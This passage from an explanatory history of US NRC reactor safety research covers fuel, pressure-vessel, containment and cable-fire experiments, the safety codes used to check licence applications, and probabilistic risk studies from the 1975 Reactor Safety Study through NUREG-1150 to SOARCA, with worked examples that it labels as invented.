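One critic objected that the NRC was acting only to save money and that full-scale data on emergency water were not yet available. The NRC replied that researchers had completed one full-scale test, which showed more margin than the small models had suggested, and that owners would have to allow for any remaining uncertainty. That was a fair defence of the general approach, but a single test was weak evidence about the effect of scale. Outside reviewers had also questioned whether the NRC's own method of estimating uncertainty would work for small leaks and for the later stages of refilling. The Federal Register notice records these doubts and the NRC's decision to proceed before they were settled.

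### Damaged fuel in the Power Burst Facility

The Power Burst Facility was an Idaho reactor built around a separately cooled tube. Operators put test fuel in the tube and used the surrounding core to heat it, either gradually or in a burst lasting a fraction of a second. From 1975 the NRC paid for the main safety tests and set their aims, and DOE's contractor carried them out.

Some tests simulated the sudden ejection of a control rod, which would make the power surge before the reactor could shut down. NRC guidance from 1974 allowed the heat content of the fuel to reach 280 calories per gram in such an accident, a limit based on experiments in the 1960s, mainly with unused fuel. When the Idaho researchers tested fuel rods close to this limit between 1978 and 1980, the fuel swelled and broke up, and debris blocked part of the cooling channel.

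In 1980 the Idaho researchers traced the discrepancy to a mistake in how the NRC had used the older experiments. The original 280 calories per gram was the total energy put into the fuel, some of which escapes as heat before the fuel reaches its peak. The guidance had applied that number to the heat still in the fuel at the peak, where the equivalent was about 230. NRC staff argued that realistic calculations for power plants came out far below either number, and the guidance did not change until 2007, when the NRC adopted 230 in interim criteria. By then French and Japanese tests had also shown that fuel could fail at much lower energies after long use. The NRC published the final criteria in 2020.

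The second group of tests followed the accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the core melted. The NRC acknowledged in 1986 that its regulatory models of radioactive releases did not represent what had happened there. Between 1982 and 1985, Idaho researchers overheated four bundles of about 30 short fuel rods each until parts of them melted. They measured the hydrogen and radioactive material that the rods released and later cut the bundles open. Foreign partners contributed to the program.

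In the first test, which had plenty of steam, roughly three-quarters of the zirconium in the tubes reacted and produced hydrogen. In the other three, where steam was scarce, the share was between about a quarter and a third. Regulators therefore could not estimate the amount of hydrogen from core temperature alone. Together with experiments elsewhere, the results supported a new estimate of how much radioactive material leaves a melting core, and when. The NRC published the estimate in 1995 and let owners of existing plants use it from 1999. Many have since used it to justify looser requirements for equipment such as filters and valves.

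The Power Burst Facility went on standby in 1985 (Idaho National Laboratory). The Idaho laboratory now does similar work in the Transient Reactor Test Facility (TREAT), which DOE restarted in 2017. One series of tests there, still running in 2025, is part of FIDES. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, set up this group of joint fuel experiments in 2021. Researchers expose fuel that has spent a long time in a power plant to sudden surges of power in TREAT and in a Japanese test reactor. The results matter to the NRC because plant owners want permission to leave fuel in their reactors for longer. The NRC largely set the program at the Power Burst Facility, but in FIDES it is one member among regulators, laboratories and companies from about a dozen countries.

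### Cracks in thick steel at Oak Ridge

The steel vessel around a reactor's core has no backup, unlike most of the reactor's safety systems. Its walls are 8 to 12 inches (20 to 30 centimetres) thick, and a large rupture could drain the cooling water faster than any pump could replace it. The AEC began the Heavy-Section Steel Technology program at Oak Ridge in 1967 to find out how cracks behave in steel this thick. The NRC later took over the program's funding and direction.

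Neutrons from the core slowly make the steel more brittle by knocking iron atoms out of position and helping copper impurities gather into tiny clusters. Steel normally resists cracking because its layers of atoms can slide past one another and blunt the tip of a crack. The displaced atoms and clusters make this sliding harder. All vessel steel becomes brittle when it is cold enough, and neutron damage raises the temperature at which this happens. A weld that was tough at room temperature when new may be tough only at much higher temperatures after several decades.

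The danger is greatest when cold emergency water enters a hot vessel that is still under high pressure, an event called pressurized thermal shock. The inner surface cools and contracts faster than the metal behind it, which pulls open any crack on the inside, and the pressure adds to the pull. In 1978 an electrical fault at the Rancho Seco plant in California cooled the vessel by about 300°F in roughly an hour while the pressure stayed high. The vessel was fairly new and survived, but the event led the NRC to ask how an older one would have fared.

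Oak Ridge tested vessels with steel walls 6 inches thick, large enough to hold cracks of realistic size. In one test, the engineers cut a flaw more than 5 inches deep and 18 inches long near a repaired weld. The vessel withstood more than twice its design pressure without bursting. For the thermal shock tests, they heated thick steel cylinders with cracks on the inner surface, then chilled that surface with liquid nitrogen. In the mid-1980s they repeated the experiment on vessels under pressure and recorded temperatures through the wall and the crack's movement.

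The cracks often jumped forward and then stopped in the warmer, tougher steel farther from the inner surface. If the crack tip had been stretched while warm, the crack was also less likely to start again as the metal cooled. The National Bureau of Standards worked with Oak Ridge to study this behavior, using a machine that could pull with six million pounds of force to test plates 4 inches thick and nearly 30 feet long. Such tests let the researchers check the formulas for when a crack in thick metal starts and stops.

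Oak Ridge could not expose an entire test vessel to decades of neutrons, so its engineers made the steel brittle by cooling it and measured the effects of radiation on smaller samples. The test vessel's wall was also thinner than a real one, so it cooled through more quickly and the stress inside it changed at a different rate. Engineers could therefore use the tests to check the method of calculation, but not to determine the safe life of a power plant directly.

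Using the results, the NRC decided not to shut down eight older reactors with high-copper welds, because even the most vulnerable vessel had enough margin for the time being. It based this decision partly on studies of how cold water mixes with hot water in the vessel, including work by the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power companies fund. The NRC also used the results in a stricter rule it issued in 1985, 10 CFR 50.61, which required owners to forecast how brittle their vessels would become.

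Under the rule, an owner calculates a reference temperature for the end of the licence. A higher temperature means more brittle steel. Since an amendment in 1991 the formula has been:

reference temperature = starting value + margin + C × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)

The factor C depends on the copper and nickel in the steel, and f is the neutron dose in units of 10¹⁹ fast neutrons per square centimetre. When f is 1, the shift equals C. Doubling the dose from there adds only about 19 percent to the shift; much of the damage therefore comes early. The limits are 270°F (132°C) for plates and lengthwise welds, and 300°F (149°C) for welds that run around the vessel. An owner who expects to exceed a limit must reduce the neutron dose where practical, for example by putting used fuel at the edge of the core. If that is not enough, the owner must justify continued operation to the NRC.

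By the 2000s the NRC had better data on flaws in real vessels and better models of overcooling accidents. Using data from industry, its staff and Oak Ridge studied three plants and concluded that the old limits were stricter than the risk required. In 2010 the NRC added a voluntary alternative, 10 CFR 50.61a. For most vessels its limits are 269°F for welds running along the vessel, 312°F for those running around it and 356°F for plates. The first figure is almost the same as the old limit, but the new calculation leaves out the margin that the old one added, which could be as much as 66°F for a weld.

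To qualify for this relief, an owner must inspect the vessel with ultrasound and show that its flaws are no worse than the NRC assumed. The NRC let the Palisades plant in Michigan use the alternative in 2015, two years before its vessel would have reached one of the older limits. The research office continued to support the rule, and its 2016 list of recent publications included a technical basis for guidance on applying it (NRC).

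### Containment models at Sandia

Engineers design a containment building, with safety factors, to withstand the pressure of a loss-of-coolant accident, but a melting core could raise the pressure much higher. After Three Mile Island, the NRC wanted to know how much higher the pressure could go and whether the building would leak slowly or burst.

Sandia built models of several types of containment, covered them with strain gauges and other sensors, and pumped in gas until they failed. The NRC sponsored the first large models alone. It sponsored the two built in the 1990s with Japan's Nuclear Power Engineering Corporation, which had Japanese government funding. The figures below are pressures above atmospheric, in megapascals.

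| Model | Year of failure test | Design pressure | Highest pressure reached | Ratio | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1:8 scale | 1984 | 0.28 | 1.34 | 4.9 | Burst |
| Reinforced concrete with steel liner, 1:6 scale | 1987 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.2 | Liner tore and leaked |
| Steel, 1:10 scale | 1996 | 0.78 | 4.66 | 6.0 | Tore near the equipment hatch |
| Prestressed concrete with steel liner, 1:4 scale | 2000 and 2001 | 0.39 | 1.42 | 3.6 | Leaked, then burst in a second test |

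The prestressed model began to leak at about 2.5 times its design pressure. By 3.3 times, gas was escaping as fast as the crew could add it. Sandia then sealed the inside, filled most of it with water and raised the pressure again until the model burst at 3.6 times design pressure. For people living near a plant, the leak pressure matters as much as the burst pressure, because a leak can release radioactive material but can also relieve the pressure and prevent a sudden rupture.

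The ratios do not apply directly to real buildings. Several liner tears in the prestressed model started at welds that workers had repaired or ground thin, and the number and quality of such welds do not scale with the size of the building. Engineers made the walls of the 1:10 steel model thicker than true scale so that they could be welded properly, which is why its design pressure is so high. The crews also used cool gas or water, while a real accident would produce hot steam that can soften the seals around doors and cables, so Sandia tested seals and hatches separately.

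Before the large tests, the NRC invited engineers from several countries to predict the results. They generally predicted the overall stretching of the walls more accurately than where the liner would first tear. The test data remained useful long afterwards. NRC's *Research Activities FY 2010-FY 2011* (2010) lists a joint exercise with India's nuclear regulator on predicting how containments behave in severe accidents.

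The NRC used the test results in risk studies and in 2010 guidance on calculating how a containment would respond beyond its design pressure. The tests supported the view that existing containment buildings have a large reserve of strength, but the NRC did not change their design pressure or allow owners to use that reserve in ordinary operation.

Research on hydrogen led to a stricter rule. Sandia burned hydrogen in a channel 100 feet long, about half the scale of the upper part of one type of containment, to see when a flame speeds up into an explosion. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute paid for 40 burns in a steel sphere 52 feet across at the Nevada test site. They also checked whether igniters could burn off the hydrogen before a dangerous amount collected. In 1985 the NRC required better hydrogen control in two types of plant with smaller, weaker containments, and made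 their owners show that safety equipment would survive a burn.

### Cable fires after Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a foam seal while using a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Operators used other pumps to keep the core covered with water. The plant had duplicate safety systems, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire to damage both.

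The NRC began paying Sandia for fire research that year. Sandia first studied whether the required distance between cable trays would stop a fire from spreading. In 1977 it tested stacks of trays filled with cable that had passed the industry's standard flame test. Fires started by an electrical fault in one cable did not spread to other trays, but fires started with a gas burner did. The Union of Concerned Scientists cited the research in a petition for emergency action that November, but the NRC declined to close plants.

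In 1980 the NRC adopted detailed fire rules, known as Appendix R. In most plant areas, an owner could protect duplicate cables with a three-hour fire barrier, or with a one-hour barrier plus detectors and automatic sprinklers. The owner could also separate the cables by 20 feet with nothing flammable between them, again with detectors and automatic sprinklers. The rules were mainly a response to the Browns Ferry fire, though Sandia's tests supported the concern about closely spaced cables.

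Sandia later tested the 20-foot distance in a full-size room. Hot gas gathered under the ceiling and could damage cables 20 feet away if nobody put out the fire. The NRC left the rule as it was because it already required sprinklers as well as the distance. But the result gave NRC inspectors a reason to be careful when an owner asked to keep the distance and leave out the sprinklers.

By the late 1990s the dispute had moved from how fire spreads to what a burning cable does. When insulation melts, a live wire can touch a control wire and open a valve or start a pump without any command. Engineers call this a hot short. Plant owners thought several hot shorts were unlikely in one fire. The Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's lobby group) and the Electric Power Research Institute ran 18 tests in 2001, and Sandia took part in the measurements for the NRC. The tests showed that hot shorts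 were common enough to matter, but did not resolve the question for several kinds of circuit.

The NRC commissioned Sandia to run the CAROLFIRE tests to settle five of these questions. In 2006 the laboratory ran 78 small tests and 18 larger ones. In the small tests, lamps heated a few cables inside a metal cylinder. In the larger ones, a gas burner heated bundles of cable in trays above it. Researchers recorded the temperature of the cables, the resistance of their insulation and whether a mock control circuit switched on when it should not have. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Maryland used the data to improve fire models.

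Cables with insulation that softens when heated usually failed at about 200 to 250°C. Those with insulation that chars without melting often lasted to about 400°C. Two separate cables could short together even when both had the tougher insulation, although shorts within a single cable were much more likely. None of the false signals lasted longer than eight minutes, well below the 20 minutes that had worried the NRC. The test cables were real products of full thickness, so scale was less of a problem than in Semiscale. The main uncertainty was whether the lamps, burner and short runs of cable represented the fires and cable routes of an actual plant.

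In 2009 the NRC revised its fire guidance and set out how owners should deal with several false signals in one fire. The written rule did not change, but many owners had to look for combinations of failures they had ignored. The mock circuits in CAROLFIRE ran on alternating current, but many important valves and switches use direct current from batteries. NRC's *Research Activities 2009* (2009) lists a follow-up series, DESIREE-FIRE, for direct-current circuits.

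### Stricter rules, looser rules and no change

The NRC told Congress in 1986 that its research had led to both stricter and looser requirements. The decisions connected with these programs bear that out:

| Effect | Research | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Early Semiscale tests | Emergency cooling criteria, 1971 |
| Stricter | Vessel steel and thermal shock | 10 CFR 50.61, 1985 |
| Stricter | Hydrogen burns | Hydrogen control in weaker containments, 1985 |
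| Stricter in practice | CAROLFIRE and industry cable tests | Fire guidance, 2009 |
| Looser | Later cooling tests, including one at full scale | Realistic cooling calculations, 1988 |
| Looser | Melting fuel, including the Idaho bundles | Optional new estimate of radioactive releases, 1999 |
| Looser | New study of vessel risk | 10 CFR 50.61a, 2010 |
| No change for decades | Power surges in the Power Burst Facility | Limit corrected in 2007 |
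| No change to the rule | 20-foot cable separation | Appendix R kept |
| No change to design pressures | Containment models | Later guidance on analysis only |

Research sometimes showed that the NRC could loosen a rule without making plants less safe. For years the agency had required plant owners to assume that a large pipe could snap in two without warning, so they installed massive steel restraints to stop the broken ends from whipping around. Bending tests, together with studies of corroding steel at Argonne and elsewhere, showed that such pipes would normally leak long before they broke. The restraints also got in the way of inspectors looking for cracks and increased their exposure to radiation. The NRC therefore proposed letting owners who met strict conditions remove some of the restraints.

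The stricter rules in the table applied to every plant of the relevant type, while the looser ones were optional. An owner could keep the old calculation or pay for a new analysis to gain more power, a longer vessel life or cheaper equipment. Plant owners therefore had a financial reason to press the NRC to act on research that revealed extra margin. They had no such reason to press for action on the Power Burst Facility's surge tests, because the correction would only have lowered a limit.

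## Computer codes and plant risk studies

The experiments at Idaho, Oak Ridge and Sandia each covered a few conditions. A licence application describes one plant, where a pipe could break at any of hundreds of places while any of several pumps is out of service. Nobody can test all those cases, so engineers calculate them with safety codes, computer programs that simulate part of a reactor's behaviour. The applicant runs a code to show that the plant would stay within the NRC's limits. NRC staff can then analyse the same plant with their own code and assumptions.

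### What the main codes compute

The national laboratories wrote most of the NRC's codes, often while the same laboratories were running the experiments behind the formulas.

| Code | What it computes | Who built it |
|---|---|---|
| RELAP5 | Flow of water and steam through the cooling system, in one dimension | Idaho |
| TRACE | The same, in one or three dimensions | The NRC and its contractors, from Los Alamos and Idaho codes |
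| MELCOR | Melting of the core, pressure in the containment and release of radioactive material | Sandia |
| MACCS | Spread of the release off site, evacuation, radiation doses, health effects and costs | Sandia |
| SCALE | Nuclear physics, including the fuel's radioactive contents and decay heat | Oak Ridge |
| SAPHIRE | How often combinations of failures would damage the core | Idaho |

The NRC's *Computer Codes* catalogue, last reviewed in August 2025, describes TRACE as the agency's flagship code for modeling coolant flow. TRACE merges RELAP5 with TRAC-P and TRAC-B, two codes that each cover one of the common types of water reactor. The NRC plans to phase out maintenance of RELAP5, though many organizations still use it.

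A few of the NRC's codes come from outside the national laboratories. PARCS, which simulates the chain reaction in the core in three dimensions, is named after Purdue University. In 2024 the NRC released FAVPRO, a code for analyzing cracks in reactor vessels, which it developed with two private firms to replace an older code from Oak Ridge.

One code's results often become another's inputs. SCALE calculates how much radioactive material the fuel contains and how much heat it gives off. Analysts put those figures into MELCOR to estimate what escapes from a melting core, then use MACCS to follow the release downwind. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Accident Analysis*, the laboratory supplies the SCALE figures to the nuclear industry as well as to the NRC.

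A flow code such as TRACE divides the vessel, pipes and steam generators into cells. For each cell it calculates the mass, energy and momentum of the water and steam, including what flows in from neighbouring cells. It then moves forward by a small fraction of a second and repeats the calculation. The laws of physics determine the totals, but friction, boiling and the drag of steam on water require formulas fitted to experiments, and most arguments about a flow code concern those formulas.

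### A confirmatory calculation

According to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Research*, several branches of the research office maintain codes and use them to check applicants. The steps below follow the usual course of such a check, but the plant and all the numbers are invented.

Suppose the owner of a pressurized water reactor wants to use a new type of fuel at higher power. The owner must show that the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, would stay below the 2,200°F (1,204°C) limit after a pipe break. In the application, the owner reports a peak cladding temperature of 1,922°F (1,050°C).

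NRC staff first collect the data they need for their own model: the size and height of the pipes and tanks, pump performance, fuel dimensions and the power of the hottest rod. Nearly all of this comes from the applicant. The staff can compare it with drawings and inspection records, but they do not measure the plant again.

The staff then build a TRACE model and use it to simulate normal operation. If the simulated temperatures and flows do not match the plant's, the model contains a mistake. Once the values match, the staff simulate the break, assume that one emergency pump fails, and track the hottest fuel rod.

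Both calculations show the hottest part of the rod at 850°C when emergency water begins to rise through the core. Each metre of rod there produces 1,500 watts of decay heat, and 200 joules are enough to warm it by 1°C. Steam and droplets carry some of the heat away, so:

warming rate = (heat produced − heat removed) / heat needed per degree

The two codes differ slightly on the heat removed. The warming lasts 200 seconds in both.

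| | Applicant | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Heat removed from each metre | 1,300 watts | 1,240 watts |
| Warming rate | 1.0°C per second | 1.3°C per second |
| Total rise | 200°C | 260°C |
| Peak temperature | 1,050°C (1,922°F) | 1,110°C (2,030°F) |
| Margin below 2,200°F | 278°F | 170°F |

A difference of less than 5 percent in the cooling removes more than a third of the applicant's margin. The warming rate depends on a small difference between two large quantities of heat, so a small error in either one can change the rate substantially. A real code would also include the heat from zirconium reacting with steam, which would widen the gap.

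Both results are within the limit, but the staff want to know why they differ. When they put the applicant's cooling formula into their own model, the peak falls to 1,050°C, so the formula is the cause. They also try the lowest pressure the licence would allow in the emergency water tanks. The steam then removes only 1,120 watts, and the cladding reaches 1,230°C (2,246°F), which is over the limit.

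The NRC now sends the applicant written questions, known as requests for additional information. It asks which experiments support the cooling formula for this fuel, and whether the applicant has analysed the lowest tank pressure. The applicant could supply new test data, correct the analysis, reduce the power of the hottest rods or promise to keep the tanks at a higher pressure.

The licence would still be based on the applicant's calculation, corrected if necessary. The staff use the NRC's result to decide which parts of that calculation to question, and even an imperfect model can be useful for this. Because the staff do not repeat every calculation in an application, they also have to judge which ones to check.

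### Testing the codes

Engineers validate a code by comparing its predictions with measurements. Some tests isolate one process, such as steam holding back falling water. Others, like those in the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, include a whole cooling system. A code can pass the first kind of test and fail the second if the processes interact in ways its developers did not expect.

The NRC has published comparisons of RELAP5 with two small-leak tests in the Idaho reactor, and of TRAC with events at the Ringhals power plant in Sweden, where valves had shut off the steam or feedwater by mistake. The Swedish events happened in full-size reactors, which removes the problem of scale, but they were much milder than a pipe break.

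Partner countries do much of this work. The NRC gives them its flow codes, and in return they test the codes, report errors and suggest improvements. They also contribute experiments and plant records that the NRC would otherwise have to pay for or do without.

A good match between a code's calculation and a test is weaker evidence if the engineers already knew the test result. They may have adjusted the model until it fitted, and two errors may have cancelled out. Predictions made beforehand, like those the NRC invited for Sandia's tests of containment models, are a harder test. Results also depend on the user, and an inexperienced one can get a poor answer even from a validated code. In international exercises, teams have used the same code to calculate the same experiment and reached noticeably different answers because they divided the system into cells differently or chose different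 options.

MELCOR is harder to validate than TRACE because nobody runs experiments that melt a full-size core. Its developers have data from small fuel bundles and from the accidents at Three Mile Island and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, but the accident records are incomplete. MELCOR also uses simplified models so that it can run quickly.

### When both sides use the same code

Companies that design reactors often base their codes on the laboratories' codes. Framatome's S-RELAP5 and NuScale's NRELAP5 descend from Idaho's RELAP5, and both Westinghouse and General Electric have built codes on versions of TRAC. The NRC's TRACE also descends from the RELAP5 and TRAC families. In other cases, companies and the NRC use the same code. Plant owners use MACCS in licence renewal applications, and the NRC uses it to weigh the costs and benefits of new safety requirements. According to the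 NRC, outside users can register to download it.

Sharing a code has several advantages. The staff already understand the program, a large group of users finds more errors than a small one, and a public code is easier to examine than a proprietary one. The drawback is that an error in the shared equations appears in both sides' calculations.

Suppose, for illustration, that each side has a 5 percent chance of a serious error. If the errors are independent, both sides will be wrong 0.25 percent of the time. If half of each side's risk comes from equations they share, that rises to about 2.6 percent. The second calculation still helps, but far less than it would if the errors were independent. Engineers face the same problem with duplicate safety pumps, which can fail together if both have the same faulty part.

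| What the two sides share | Errors the NRC can still find | Errors the NRC may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plant data only | Most modelling mistakes and weak formulas | Wrong plant data |
| Plant data and equations | Input mistakes and favourable choices of options | Wrong plant data and flaws in the equations |
| Plant data, equations and experiments | Input mistakes and favourable choices of options | All of the above, and behaviour that the experiments did not reveal |

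Work after the Fukushima accident showed how much a second code can add. The Electric Power Research Institute owns a severe-accident code called MAAP, which has a different origin from MELCOR. In 2014 the institute and Sandia compared how the two codes modeled the accident in Fukushima's Unit 1. They traced much of the disagreement to one assumption about whether gas can still flow through a collapsed core. A second team using MELCOR could have repeated the calculation without discovering how much the results depended on that assumption.

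For a water reactor, the NRC can use decades of large experiments to partly make up for sharing a code with the applicant. As the invented example shows, a user who is free to change the applicant's assumptions also provides real independence. But only new measurements or a code with different equations can expose a flaw in the equations they share.

### Codes for advanced reactors

This dependence is a greater concern for advanced reactors, most of which do not use ordinary water. The NRC's water-reactor codes did not cover them well, and writing a complete new set would have taken years. The NRC's *FY2021-23 Planned Research Activities* (2021) includes support for the Comprehensive Reactor Analysis Bundle, which combines the agency's codes with others that DOE's laboratories wrote for reactor development. The DOE codes include BISON, from Idaho, for fuel behaviour, and SAM, from Argonne,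 for coolant flow.

In 2025 and 2026 the NRC's main tools for these reactors have been this bundle and its own SCALE, MELCOR and MACCS codes, which it extended to cover accidents in the new designs. Oak Ridge also adapts TRACE for advanced reactors. The August 2025 catalogue adds a program, developed under a contract with Argonne, for checking metal parts used at high temperatures.

Using DOE's codes saved the NRC money and gave it tools before the applications arrived. But DOE wrote the codes to help developers succeed, and developers use them too. Kairos Power, which is building a test reactor in Tennessee, bases parts of its safety analysis on its own versions of two DOE codes, BISON and SAM. If the NRC checks that analysis with BISON and SAM, it relies on the same equations as Kairos and probably on many of the same experiments.

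SCALE and MELCOR give the NRC another way to check some of the results, because other teams wrote them. But all these codes need nuclear data, and the NRC had ordered its 2019 Oak Ridge study because the data for advanced reactors had gaps. Changing codes does not fill those gaps, so the NRC needs independent experiments more for these reactors than for water reactors, for which it has many more test results.

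### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

A confirmatory calculation usually starts by assuming an accident and does not show how likely that accident is, or whether the applicant has overlooked a worse one. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full attempt to estimate the probability and consequences of severe accidents. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which began under the Atomic Energy Commission and covered two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

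The analysts used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as the loss of outside electricity, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. In an invented example, outside power fails once in ten years, the emergency generators then fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the crew fails to restore power in time one time in ten. If nothing else could cool the core, it would be damaged once in 100,000 years (0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year).

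A later review panel, whose report appears in Taylor (1990), *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, wrote that engineers had generally expected a severe accident about once in a million years of reactor operation, possibly with great loss of life. According to the panel, the study found that core damage was much more likely than that but would usually harm far fewer people. Small leaks and ordinary disturbances turned out to matter more than the rupture of the largest pipe, which had dominated the hearings on emergency cooling. The analysts also found that if certain valves failed at Surry, high-pressure water could burst low-pressure pipes outside the containment and open a direct path for radioactive material to escape.

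The study's executive summary went further than the analysis, extending the results from two plants to the whole industry and comparing the risk with that of floods, hurricanes and meteorites. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported the following year. The group considered the basic method sound but criticized the summary and some of the calculations. It thought that the true risk could be higher or lower than the estimate and that the study had probably understated the uncertainty.

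In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary and restricted the use of the results. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later began with an ordinary disturbance and a small leak, the kind of accident the study had ranked among the most likely. The NRC soon returned to risk analysis and put more money into research on melting cores.

The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers more than its estimates of their frequency. The study had put the rate of core-damage accidents at Surry at 4.6 per 100,000 years of operation. US commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by 1979, so at that rate the chance of at least one such accident was about 2 percent. A single accident could not disprove the estimate, but it gave the NRC a reason to take the Lewis group's warning about uncertainty seriously.

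### How NUREG-1150 calculated risk

The NRC updated the study in the 1980s. The update, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150, covers five plants as they were in about March 1988. Sandia analysed four of them, and Idaho and Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York analysed the fifth, Zion.

The analysts estimated how often each type of accident would happen, how likely it was to lead to each size of release, and how much harm that release would do. In symbols:

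risk = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ × pᵢⱼ × Cⱼ

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of accident i, pᵢⱼ is the probability that it leads to release j, and Cⱼ is the harm from that release. The two sums run over every combination of accident and release.

The invented plant below has two types of accident. In a blackout, the containment usually holds. In a bypass accident, radioactive material escapes through a pipe that leads outside the containment. A small release eventually causes 10 cancer deaths and a large one causes 2,000.

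| Accident and release | Accidents per year | Probability of the release | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, small | 0.00002 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.00019 |
| Blackout, large | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 0.00200 |
| Bypass, small | 0.000002 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.000002 |
| Bypass, large | 0.000002 | 0.90 | 2,000 | 0.00360 |
| Total | | | | 0.00579 |

The bypass accident is ten times rarer than the blackout but accounts for 62 percent of the risk. An owner who looked only at the frequency of core damage would improve the emergency generators first and might neglect the valves, which matter more to public safety.

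The analysts replaced many single numbers with ranges of possible values. They divided each range into slices of equal probability, drew one value from each slice, and combined the draws at random. They then repeated the risk calculation for every combination, which gave them a range of results. This method addressed one of the main criticisms of the 1975 study, though the ranges often came from judgment.

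### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Experiments could not settle some of the most important questions, such as whether molten fuel would melt through the steel shell of Peach Bottom's containment. The NRC's contractors put these questions to seven panels of 3 to 10 experts each, drawn from industry, universities, the NRC and the laboratories.

The experts first practised estimating probabilities on almanac questions with known answers, because people tend to be too sure of their estimates. They heard presentations on the evidence and then had one to four months to prepare. At a final meeting they discussed their methods but did not share their estimates, so that nobody would feel pressure to agree. Interviewers then took each expert's estimates, usually in private, and the analysts averaged them with equal weights.

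Averaging expert estimates with equal weights can give one dissenter a lot of influence. If four experts put the chance of a failure at 1 in 1,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100, the average is 2.8 in 1,000, nearly three times the majority's estimate. The dissenter may be right, but a reader who sees only the average cannot tell that the experts disagreed.

Sandia employees served on every panel that the report lists, and they made up three of the ten experts on containment strength. They were obvious choices, since Sandia had run the containment tests. But the laboratory also analysed four of the plants and wrote several of the codes, so its views could influence the results at more than one stage.

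### What the study found

The frequencies below are average estimates for accidents that begin with failures or errors inside the plant. They exclude fires and earthquakes.

| Plant | Type of reactor | Core-damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Surry, Virginia | Pressurized water | 40 |
| Zion, Illinois | Pressurized water | 340, or about 60 after changes |
| Sequoyah, Tennessee | Pressurized water | 57 |
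| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | Boiling water | 4.5 |
| Grand Gulf, Mississippi | Boiling water | 4 |

Zion's owner committed to changes that would make some of the most important accidents less frequent. At Surry, the loss of all alternating-current power accounted for about two-thirds of the estimated frequency of core damage, partly because the batteries would last only about four hours. Surry also had pipes that let one reactor draw water from the other's safety systems. Without them, the estimate would have been about three times as high.

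The two boiling water reactors had the lowest frequencies of core damage, but their containments were more likely to fail early if the core melted. Surry and Zion had large, strong containments, but in about 12 percent of core-damage accidents at Surry, radioactive material would bypass the containment.

The NRC compared the results with its safety goals. One goal is that a reactor should raise a neighbour's ordinary risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1%. For accidents beginning inside the plant, all five reactors were well within the goals for early deaths and cancer. The analysts studied fire risk only at Surry and Peach Bottom, and both also met the goals for fires.

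The analysts used the same plant model to calculate Surry's risk of core damage from earthquakes with two sets of earthquake estimates, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Electric Power Research Institute. The laboratory's estimates led to an average of 120 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, and the institute's led to 25. The NRC considered both sets of estimates sound and reported both results, but it did not calculate the harm to the public from earthquakes in the main report. Its favourable comparison with the safety goals therefore leaves out what may have been Surry's largest source of core damage.

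### What the reviewers thought

The first draft, in 1987, drew about 800 pages of public comments and so much criticism that the NRC's contractors substantially changed the analysis. A nine-member committee under Herbert Kouts, with members from Germany, Sweden and Britain, spent about a year reviewing the second draft. The committee called the study a major advance and urged the NRC to publish it without further research, in a report that Taylor sent to the commissioners in August 1990. An American Nuclear Society committee also recommended publication.

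The Kouts committee thought the weakest parts of the study were its treatment of human error and its use of expert opinion. It thought the expert panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience. The event trees for a melting core had about 100 branching points each, which the committee believed was more detail than existing knowledge could support. The analysts also did not carry the uncertainty about health effects and other consequences through to the final results, so the published ranges were too narrow in that respect.

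The study did not cover sabotage, accidents during shutdown or most cases in which operators take a wrong action rather than fail to take the right one. The Union of Concerned Scientists later objected that plant risk studies looked only at the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools could also cause serious harm. Leaving out such dangers lowers the estimated risk without widening its uncertainty range.

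The reviewers knew the subject well but came from a small field. Rasmussen, who had directed the 1975 study, and the chairman of the American Nuclear Society's review both sat on the Kouts committee. The two committees agreed on publication, but their agreement carries less weight because their memberships overlapped.

The committee thought the study was most valuable as a guide for analysing other plants. In 1988 the NRC had asked every plant owner to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and nearly all chose to do their own risk studies. Comparing two designs or two repairs can be useful even if the total risk is uncertain, because many of the same errors affect both.

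### SOARCA and the risk models in use today

In 2007 the NRC began the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), another study of the Surry and Peach Bottom plants. Sandia used MELCOR and MACCS to analyze a few important accidents in much more detail than NUREG-1150 had. World Nuclear News reported in *Low risk from major accident consequences* that the draft results indicated essentially no immediate deaths and a very small increase in cancer. In the final study, which the NRC published in 2012, the simulated accidents generally released less radioactive material than older studies had assumed and developed more slowly, which left more time for evacuation.

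SOARCA cannot replace NUREG-1150's estimate of total risk, because it did not add up the risks from all possible accidents. Its finding that the cancer risk from the accidents it studied was millions of times lower than the ordinary risk also needs some care. For a long blackout at Peach Bottom, the study used a frequency of about 3 in a million per year. If the accident happened, a person living within 10 miles would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying of cancer from it. Multiplying the two gives about 3 in 10 billion per year, whereas about 1 American in 500 dies of cancer each year. Most of the difference comes from the accident's low estimated frequency, which SOARCA took from earlier risk models.

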